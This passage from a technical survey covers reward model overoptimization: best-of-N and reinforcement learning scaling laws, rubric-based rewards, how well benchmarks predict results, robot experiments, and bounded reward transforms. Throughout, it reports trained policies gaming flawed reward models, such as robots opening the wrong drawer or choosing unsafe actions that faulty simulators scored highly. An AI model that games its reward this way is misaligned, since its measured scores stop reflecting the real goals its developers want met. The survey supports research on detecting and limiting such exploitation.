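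In one robotics experiment, a reward model's good overall accuracy hid the errors that training exploited. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that judges from camera images whether the robot has carried out an instruction. The simulator recorded which drawer the robot actually opened.

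Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training against Robometer and 10.0% after training on true task completion.

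A developer who tested Robometer in advance would have found that it scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. But in most of those failures the robot achieved little, which makes them easy to score low. Successes outscored wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Based on the proportion of each kind of failure, successes must have outscored the other failures about 91% of the time.

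Wrong-drawer failures could become more common without outscoring successes. When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more likely if its average score exceeds the average over all the outcomes it can replace, and Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures well above the many attempts that made no progress. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict the results of a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube. They predicted that training would increase stacking of the wrong cube in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong-cube stacking rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

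Average success rose throughout, so a developer watching only that number would have missed the problem. Whether true reward also rose depends on how much worse it is to open the wrong drawer than to do nothing. If a success is worth 1, a wrong-drawer failure is worth -1 and other failures are worth 0, training against Robometer brought no net gain.

### Rubrics that separate the best answers

To reduce errors among the highest scores, Zhang and colleagues tested a method of their own that replaces the learned score with a rubric. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 writes a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checks an answer against each criterion, and the answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. To make the rubric better at telling answers apart, GPT-4.1 compares two answers and adds or revises criteria to capture how they differ. The longer version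 repeats this step, each time comparing the two answers from a pool that score highest under the current rubric.

Zhang and colleagues varied the quality of the answers that GPT-4.1 compared. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the "diverse" pool held 16 answers from a wider set of strong models. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO against each kind of rubric and measured how often its answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the same model. They also measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. The pairs came from Qwen3-8B for the high-reward test and from the untrained base model for the low-reward test.

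| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement, high-reward pairs | Agreement, low-reward pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
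| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Every rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 less often on the high-reward pairs. This is some of the most direct evidence that scoring is less reliable at the top, but part of the gap comes from ties. Better answers tend to meet the same criteria and tie, and Zhang and colleagues counted every tie as a disagreement. A rubric could therefore score below 50% without doing worse than guessing.

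The cleanest test of the theory compares one great pair with one good pair. Rubrics from great pairs agreed with GPT-4.1 more often than rubrics from good pairs on high-reward answers and less often on low-reward ones, and they led to better policies in all three areas. The later steps are harder to interpret because agreement on low-reward pairs improved too. Adding diversity raised the win rates but slightly lowered agreement on high-reward pairs.

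In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with unrefined rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and declined quickly. Policies trained with rubrics refined on several diverse, great pairs held their gains much longer before overoptimization appeared.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge which responses won, so that differences between the rubric writer's preferences and the judge's would not affect the comparison. This follows the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The win rates therefore measure how well the rubrics conveyed GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from people's. Scores also rose on two professional benchmarks with criteria written by experts. Between the unrefined and most refined rubrics, they increased from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench and from 0.269 to 0.302 on the finance part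 of PRBench.

Training the policy to imitate the great answers gave a win rate of 35.9% on the general prompts, better than unrefined rubrics or rubrics refined on a good pair. In finance, imitation reached 26.0%, worse than every kind of rubric.

### How well benchmarks predict the result of optimization

If average accuracy hides errors among the highest-scored outputs, reward-model benchmarks should predict results less well as optimization moves further from the outputs they test. *RewardBench 2* (2025) provides evidence for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. In most of its tasks, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance on seven other tests in which each reward model chose the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model. Choosing one of 16 is much like choosing one of four, and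 including poor reward models also makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

The link was much weaker when 17 reward models guided reinforcement learning on the same language model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, with averages close to 60, as long as they started from the same base model as the policy and learned from similar kinds of prompts. When either differed, results dropped sharply, and some of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark did little to improve the policy. *RewardBench 2* advises developers to apply the recipe behind a top reward model to their own language model instead of using the published reward model as it is.

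Other papers also found that accuracy alone is a weak guide to how well a reward model works in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy led to different outcomes. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, and that how easily a reward model could be exploited mattered more.

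*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to produce smaller improvements in true reward from training, so picking the model with the best benchmark score was a bad choice. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set was a substantially better predictor. The experiments used a second reward model in place of true reward. The paper also found that outputs with mediocre scores can hold training back, so errors below the highest scores also affect the result.

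Benchmarks can also miss errors in how reward models score equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best reward models agree with human preferences 94% of the time on the original RewardBench and 84% on its successor. But these tests mostly rely on one answer being better than the others. For the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", a popular Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, scored higher than Farah, at −18.8.

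Even a reward model that orders every unequal pair correctly can lead training to favor its errors. Viswanathan and colleagues prove this for the case where true quality comes in distinct levels and the model's errors are smaller than half the gap in score between levels. Better outputs then always score higher, but two outputs on the same level almost never score the same. Once a policy mostly produces answers from the highest level, the differences in score among those answers are entirely error, and training still favors whatever raises the score. This does no harm on that prompt, since the answers are equally good, but the policy can learn a habit, such as a style of writing, and carry it over to prompts where it makes the answer worse.

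## How true quality changes with the number of samples in best-of-N

If a reward model ranks every output correctly, true reward never falls as best-of-N draws more outputs, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that no other reward model does better in best-of-N. True reward can therefore fall only if the reward model ranks some outputs incorrectly. To find out how large the decline is and where it starts, researchers need a measure of how strongly best-of-N selects and a stand-in for true reward.

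### How far best-of-N moves from the base policy

Researchers usually plot true reward against KL divergence instead of N, which lets them show best-of-N and reinforcement learning on the same axis. For best-of-N, the standard formula is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

To derive the formula, let u be an output's quantile among the base policy's outputs, ranked by score. As with max@k, best-of-N multiplies the probability of an output at quantile u by N u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs, or log N + (N − 1) E[log u]. The selected output lies below quantile u with probability u^N, so for selected outputs u^N is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and its logarithm, N log u, averages −1. Therefore log u averages −1/N, and the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

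The derivation doesn't depend on how good the scores are. Picking the last of N outputs in alphabetical order would move the policy just as far as picking the highest-scoring one. The divergence grows slowly with N, from 0.6 nats at N = 4 to 3.6 at N = 100, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000. For large N, each doubling adds about 0.7 nats.

The formula is exact only if no two draws are ever the same or tie in score. A language model has a finite set of possible outputs, so its draws can repeat. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is then an upper bound on the divergence. In the paper's simplest example, a model produces two outputs with equal probability. However large N is, selection can at most return the higher-scoring output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. In the egg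 example, always returning the padded answer gives a divergence of 3.0 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000.

The formula's error is small when N² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. If that output has a probability of one in a million, Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 0.02 nats at N = 100. At N = 1,000 the bound rises to 2 nats. The formula therefore suits long answers better than short ones, because a model rarely repeats a long answer word for word. A curve plotted against the formula's value is still a valid curve in N, since each N has one value, but the distances on the axis may be too large.

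### The first systematic measurement

Tracing a whole curve with human judgments would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. A language model produced pairs of answers to written instructions, and the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as the preferred one. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers set aside a tenth of them for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured the results with the gold model. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family.

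One large pool of answers per prompt is enough to estimate the best-of-N curve for every N up to the pool's size. For each N, we take every subset of N answers, select the answer the reward model scores highest in each, and average the gold scores of the selected answers. This makes the curve smooth, but when N equals the size of the pool there is only one subset, so the far end of the curve depends on one answer per prompt.

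With both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the average gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the two curves with different formulas. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the base policy, they found

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Gao and colleagues fitted α and β separately for each method and reward model. This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small distances. They tried versions without this flaw, but the most obvious one made much worse predictions at larger distances.

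They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, where the formula predicted the gold scores well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data. Still, using sixty times as many samples only raises d from 2.4 to 3.2, so the test extends the curve by about a third.

### Where the curves peak

For best-of-N, the slope of R is α − 2βd, which is zero at

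d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).

The gold score peaks at a distance of α/(2β), though one caption in the paper mistakenly gives this value as the maximum score. At twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large, the gain is back to zero.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. The peak is therefore at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd.

The gain returns to zero at e times the peak distance, which is about 7.4 times the divergence.

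The table works out the best-of-N formula for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Outputs drawn (N) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The peak at N = 148 is very flat. Any N between about 17 and 2,800 gives at least 90% of the maximum gain. A developer with this reward model would lose little by guessing N badly, and would need many measurements to locate the peak. Drawing 16 samples gives most of the gain with about a ninth of the compute needed for 148.

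With the same α and β, the reinforcement learning formula would peak at d = 20, or about 400 nats. The fitted values differ between the methods, so this doesn't mean reinforcement learning is safer.

### What α and β may measure

The square root of the divergence, d, is a natural axis because the winner's score rises almost linearly with it when scores are normally distributed. In the earlier Gaussian example with equal variances, the winner's score averages 3.55 at N = 100 and 4.58 at N = 1,000, which is about 1.9 times d in both cases. The winner's true reward is about 0.94 times d at both values of N. Independent normal noise therefore gives a line with α near 0.94 and β near zero. True reward rises half as fast as the score, but the noise can't bend the line downward, because a higher score always means a higher expected true reward.

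Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients this way. In their experiments too, the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d. They attribute the difference between its slope and α to ordinary noise, known as "regressional Goodhart" in a common classification of such failures. Since the gold score fell, either the noise was not of this simple kind or something else was wrong. They expect β to reflect mostly "extremal Goodhart", the failure of a reward model on outputs unlike its training data. Their example is a reward model that keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

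The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) gives a similar explanation, describing strong optimization as pushing a policy toward outputs that the training data barely cover. "Barely covered" fits best-of-N better than "outside the training data" because best-of-N returns only samples from the base policy. The 90,000 training comparisons contained 180,000 answers. If these were ordinary samples, only about three would rank in the top sixty-thousandth for their prompt, the level that best-of-60,000 reaches.

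The experiments don't test this explanation of β directly. True reward could also fall because the errors are heavy-tailed or because poor outputs have more variable scores. If a reward model favors a feature that shares a hidden cause with quality, such as length when informative answers tend to be long, the error might affect α instead. Gao and colleagues note that such an error would look much like ordinary noise in their data.

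The formula also can't hold at every distance, because its value falls without limit as d grows, but best-of-N can do no worse than the worst output the base policy produces.

### What changed the curve

Larger proxies did better, with β falling smoothly and roughly logarithmically with parameter count for both methods. α also changed smoothly for best-of-N but stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning. These trends let Gao and colleagues predict the highest gold score for a reward model of a given size. In the invented example, halving β to 0.125 would double the maximum gain and move the peak from 148 samples to 24 million.

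More training data also raised gold scores, though α and β followed a less regular pattern. New comparisons helped much more than repeated training on old ones. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once left the gold score unchanged, while training once on 8,000 comparisons raised it substantially. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on test comparisons are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data.

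Policy size made surprisingly little difference. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. Because they tested only two sizes, this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

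Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, and its gold score also began to fall at a higher divergence. Some of a trained policy's divergence may be unrelated to reward, such as a change in wording that affects neither score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing how hard different methods have optimized.

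Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but no higher gold score. The penalty limited overoptimization only by keeping the policy from moving as far, as ending training early would have done. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels during training. Suppose that a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a fresh reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

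k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

Fresh reward models would then reduce the loss associated with β but not the loss from ordinary noise, which lowers α. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail when the stages are very short.

### What the gold model leaves out

The gold score rises and falls smoothly with the number of samples only when averaged over many questions. On a single question it can change irregularly, as it did in the experiments for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about a pothole, which the gold model wrongly scored above the correct answer, at 0.55.

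The curve therefore measures how closely the outputs match the gold model's preferences. People's preferences may differ from the gold model's, and what people choose may differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues call the second gap the main limitation of their work, because optimization can exploit it too. Proxy and gold models from the same family may also share errors, which comparing them can't reveal.

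The experiments used one family of models and mainly one kind of task, although the researchers saw similar curves in a question-answering setting. They also don't expect the results to apply to a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

### How the peak depends on the number of comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a formula for the part that Gao and colleagues had found irregular, the effect of data. In their model, every possible output has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of outputs are suitable answers to any given prompt. A developer has M comparisons and allows the policy a divergence of at most K. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

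σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K sets the limit given earlier for normal variables, since moving the average by x standard deviations takes at least x²/2 nats. M sets a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs. The data contain no information about any others, so choosing an uncompared output gains nothing on average. A developer can at most find the best of the roughly 2pM compared outputs that suit the prompt. The average maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

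If σ is 1, p is 0.01 and K is unlimited, the bound is 2.3 for 600 comparisons and 4.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles it. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a reward model that come within a constant factor of the bound. They conclude that developers should increase K in line with log(pM). For best-of-N, where K is close to log N − 1, this means increasing N roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

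This theory explains why true reward stops rising, but not why it falls. In the construction, an output's score is its average true reward given the data, as in the shrinkage correction for the optimizer's curse. Maximizing such a score under a looser limit on divergence can't lower true reward on average, so the curve levels off. True reward can fall only if the reward model's scores differ from those averages.

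To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score across all values of N. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a linear fit in M. The results were similar when they replaced best-of-N with an approximation to the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

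There is strong evidence for slow growth but weaker evidence for a square root. For the smallest proxy, log M without the root fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. For the two larger proxies, the square root fitted better with noise-free labels. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, the fit dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy.

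Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. The improvement may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. If true reward was still rising at N = 8,192, the recorded peak was only the value at the largest N tested.

### Other curves, with and without a decline

The rise and fall also appears with direct alignment algorithms, which have no separate reward model and instead adjust a language model's probabilities to fit the comparisons directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such algorithms and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. As the divergence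 grew, win rates typically rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the training data.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well, so the data can't show which is right. One exception was that the largest model showed little or no decline in win rate when trained with IPO, an algorithm that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers in a pair.

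*RePO* (2025) found similar hump-shaped curves with another direct method and GPT-4 as judge. Its results confirm the general shape but don't test the dependence on √KL, because it measured optimization by the average margin between preferred and rejected answers.

Yano and colleagues distinguish four patterns for best-of-N on questions with right and wrong answers: accuracy can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. There are four because accuracy can rise or fall both from one answer to two and at very large N. Gao and colleagues' quadratic can take all four shapes, depending on the signs of α and β, but they observed only the shape in which both are positive.

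Even when accuracy keeps rising with more samples, an imperfect reward model slows the improvement. A perfect selector fails only when all N answers are wrong, and the probability of that falls exponentially with N. Yano and colleagues find that with normally distributed scores, the probability of failure falls only about as fast as a power of N. Slow improvement therefore doesn't indicate that accuracy will soon decline.

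In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a simulated robot samples N possible actions at each step and carries out the one that a learned critic scores highest. Average success across four tasks rose with N up to 32, the largest value tested, although the gain over 8 or 16 was marginal. This result is limited evidence about larger N, because a curve that peaked at N = 148 would look much the same up to 32. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-N can perform optimally at a well-chosen N and still get worse beyond it.

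### Robot actions scored by a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) also studied robots, but introduced known errors into the scores. Their policy takes camera images and an instruction and proposes short sequences of movements. A simulator predicts the result of each candidate over five control steps and scores it for progress and safety. The robot carries out the highest-scored candidate and repeats the process, up to 40 times in an episode. With N = 75, each choice can add 3.3 nats of divergence from the base policy, so a whole episode can move much further from that policy than best-of-75 moves a single written answer.

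The researchers ran 60 test cases ten times each with an accurate simulator and with three faulty ones. The first faulty simulator added random errors of about 10 centimeters to the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

| | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| N = 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
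| N = 75, average of the faulty simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Overall, selection with faulty scores still helped, but it brought only about half the gain in safe completion and a fifth of the reduction in violations. In some groups of tasks, safe completion declined as N grew. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion on a group of tasks near simulated human hands fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. In another group, it fell from 34% at N = 30 to 14% at N = 50, then partly recovered.

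Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these groups after seeing the results, which is itself selection on noisy estimates. Each percentage in the first group comes from 50 episodes, so the 12-point drop has a standard error of about 8 points if the episodes are independent. With more repetitions, the first group showed a similar drop, from 77% to 64%, but the pattern in the second group was weaker.

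Measurements from a frying-pan placement task show more directly how selection favors errors. With noisy positions, increasing N from 5 to 75 raised the average predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate simulator's score for the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, whereas its success rate reached 100% with accurate scores.

Screening out actions that look unsafe doesn't solve the problem. Khattar and colleagues took the candidates saved from runs with noisy positions, removed those with a predicted violation and picked the remaining candidate with the best progress score. The number of selected actions that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this increase may be because the count with 5 candidates left out 268 decisions where no action looked safe, while the count with 75 included every decision.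 For the other two faults, the number of unsafe actions that the simulator had predicted to be safe also rose with N, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

The researchers then kept N at 75 but, instead of always picking the top-scored candidate, used soft selection, which picks one at random with higher-scored candidates more likely. They tried four degrees of sharpness, and the table gives the best one they report for each fault.

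| Fault in the simulator | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, top score | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

The best sharpness differed between the faults, and the softest setting lost most of the benefit of selection. The improvements are also uncertain. With 600 episodes per setting, a difference in safe completion has a standard error of about 3 points, and choosing the best of four settings after the fact exaggerates the gain. With two of the faulty simulators, soft selection even beat the 49.8% from always taking the top score from the accurate simulator. This may be chance, or the reason may be that the accurate score covers only the next five steps and is itself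 an imperfect guide to finishing the task.

Khattar and colleagues also tried reweighting safety and progress in the score. This removed the decline near human hands, where safe completion rose from 80% at N = 30 to 86% at N = 75. But across all held-out test cases, reweighting lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% when the arm responded too weakly. With noisy positions, the fitting procedure gave predicted safety no weight, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

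## What bounded and concave transforms change in theory

If overrated outputs collect among the highest scores, developers can make high scores count for less by passing each score through a function and optimizing the result. The function depends only on the score, so it treats an overrated output the same as an excellent one with the same score. It can help only by changing how strongly the system favors high scores, and its effect on that depends on the objective.

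### Three ways to flatten high scores

A cap replaces every score above a limit c with c, so those scores become equal. Scores below c do not change. Developers can also add a floor, which raises every score below a lower limit to that limit.

A sigmoid transform, σ(U − r), converts the score U to a value between 0 and 1, where r is a reference score. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets r to the score of another answer to the same prompt, written by the base policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the scores are right, the transformed score is the probability that a judge would prefer the output to that answer.

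A log-sigmoid transform is log σ(U − r). It approaches zero as the score rises, but has no lower limit.

| Score minus reference | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Slope of the sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Log-sigmoid | −4.02 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Slope of the log-sigmoid | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

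The log-sigmoid is concave everywhere because its slope decreases as the score rises, but the sigmoid is concave only above the reference. When the score U is far below the reference r, the sigmoid is approximately e^(U − r), so maximizing its average is similar to maximizing exponential utility with η = 1, which is risk-seeking. Therefore, even though the sigmoid is bounded, it favors the best-scored outputs more than the raw score does when the reference is far above the scores of most of the policy's outputs.

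Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid transform from the goal of sampling only the base policy's good outputs, where an output is good if a judge would prefer it to a reference answer. By Bayes' rule, a policy that does this gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) P(good | y). The optimal policy under a KL penalty gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(reward/β). At β = 1, the two policies match if the reward is log P(good | y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, this reward is log σ(U − r), where U is the output's score and r is the reference answer's score.

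This derivation assumes the scores are correct, but the transform also changes how training responds to errors in them. Suppose one output would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second output's odds relative to the first by 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such outputs apart.

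The reference has to be set separately for each prompt, because Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point of each prompt's scores arbitrary. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues use the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores on the prompt. If the reference is much too high, nearly all outputs lie where the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the transform has almost no effect. If it is much too low, the transformed reward levels off while the outputs are still poor.

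### Best-of-N and tied scores

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Sigmoids and log-sigmoids are strictly increasing, so they keep that order, and best-of-N returns the same output with or without them. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a policy to imitate best-of-N, and its objective doesn't change either, because it uses only each score's rank among the base policy's outputs. Rounding can create an exception. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once the score is more than about 6.2 points above the reference, so all such outputs tie.

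A cap on the reward changes which output best-of-N chooses only by creating ties. If best-of-N breaks ties at random and N is so large that some draws almost certainly exceed the cap, it returns a random draw from all outputs above the cap. Kwa and colleagues suggest that selecting by a threshold could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions.

In the earlier example with rare exploits, best-of-N without a cap eventually returns an exploit, with a true reward of −2. A cap at 3 gives an average true reward of 2.73, while a cap at 4 gives −0.40. The best cap would be about 2.8. The benefit therefore depends on knowing where the errors begin to dominate. Breaking ties by the raw score would also remove the benefit, because it would select the same output as using no cap.

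Whether a cap helps can depend on how the errors are distributed. In the earlier example where half of the outputs are good, a cap at 2 with very large N raises the chance of returning a good output from 50% to 89% under power-law errors, but lowers it from nearly 100% to 87% under normal errors.

Strictly increasing transforms can change which answer best-of-N picks when a developer adds several scores together. Wang and colleagues compare two answers. The first would beat its reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while the second would do so 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. The raw scores, measured from their references, add up to about 4.39 for both answers, but the sum of the log-sigmoids is higher for the first. If judgments on the two properties are independent, that sum is the log of the probability that an answer is good on both, and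 this probability is 81% for the first answer and 45% for the second.

### Slope against upper-tail weight in max@k

Transforming the scores in max@k training changes how much the policy gains from the winning output, but not which of the k outputs wins. The objective becomes the average of f(max U), where f is the transform.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, show what f has to offset. With a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes max@k also maximizes the plain average of a transformed score. The slope of that transform at score u is

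k F(u)^(k−1),

where F(u) is the share of the optimal policy's outputs that score u or less. The slope rises from zero for the lowest scores to k for the highest, so max@k is equivalent to training on a convex transform. If the developer first applies f, the slope becomes k F(u)^(k−1) f′(u). A falling f′ can therefore cancel some of the extra weight at the top.

The table shows this slope for k = 8 when the policy's scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The sigmoid and log-sigmoid use the 85th percentile as their reference, and the cap is at the 95th.

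| Objective | Median output | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of raw scores | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| max@8 of raw scores | 0.06 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| max@8 of log-sigmoids | 0.05 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| max@8 of sigmoids | 0.01 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| max@8 of capped scores | 0.06 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

With a log-sigmoid, max@8 still gives the median output almost no weight, but it no longer gives the most weight to the most extreme scores. The factor k F(u)^(k−1) can't exceed k, while the slope of the log-sigmoid keeps falling as the score rises. Any output that scores more than log(k − 1) above the reference (1.9 points for k = 8, 4.1 points for k = 64) therefore has less weight than in plain training on the mean.

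The effect on a large error is bigger still, because the extra credit from an error is the area under the slope's curve over the range the error covers. If the reward model overrates an output at the 99.9th percentile by another ten points, the output's credit rises by almost 80 under max@8 on raw scores, but by less than 1 with the log-sigmoid.

Averaging concavely transformed scores discourages erratic scores, whereas max@k encourages them. Spreading scores out around the same mean lowers the average of a concave function, so training on that average favors outputs that the reward model scores consistently. It also discourages variation in true reward, which may be useful. When the transform is combined with max@k, it counteracts the incentive to spread scores out, and the net effect depends on k and the shape of the transform.

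With pass-or-fail scores, no transform can shift weight away from false passes. The reward takes only two values, so an increasing transform can only change the gap between them, which has the same effect as changing β.

### A limit on exploits under a KL penalty

A bounded reward gives a guarantee when training includes a KL penalty. Suppose the reward R lies between 0 and 1. The optimal policy is π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)/Z. The exponential is at most e^(1/β). Z is the base policy's average of exponentials that are all at least 1, so Z is at least 1 too. Therefore

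π(y) ≤ e^(1/β) π₀(y).

The same limit applies to the total probability of any set of outputs. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses the general version, in which rewards between 0 and R let probabilities change by a factor of at most e^(R/β).

Suppose that exploits make up 0.1% of the base policy's outputs. At β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4, so they can make up at most 0.7% of the optimal policy's outputs, however high their raw scores. At β = 0.25, the limit is 5.5%. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so the bound exceeds 100% and sets no limit. If exploits then had a reward of 1 and all other outputs had 0, exploits would make up 96% of the optimal policy's outputs, even though the reward is bounded between 0 and 1.

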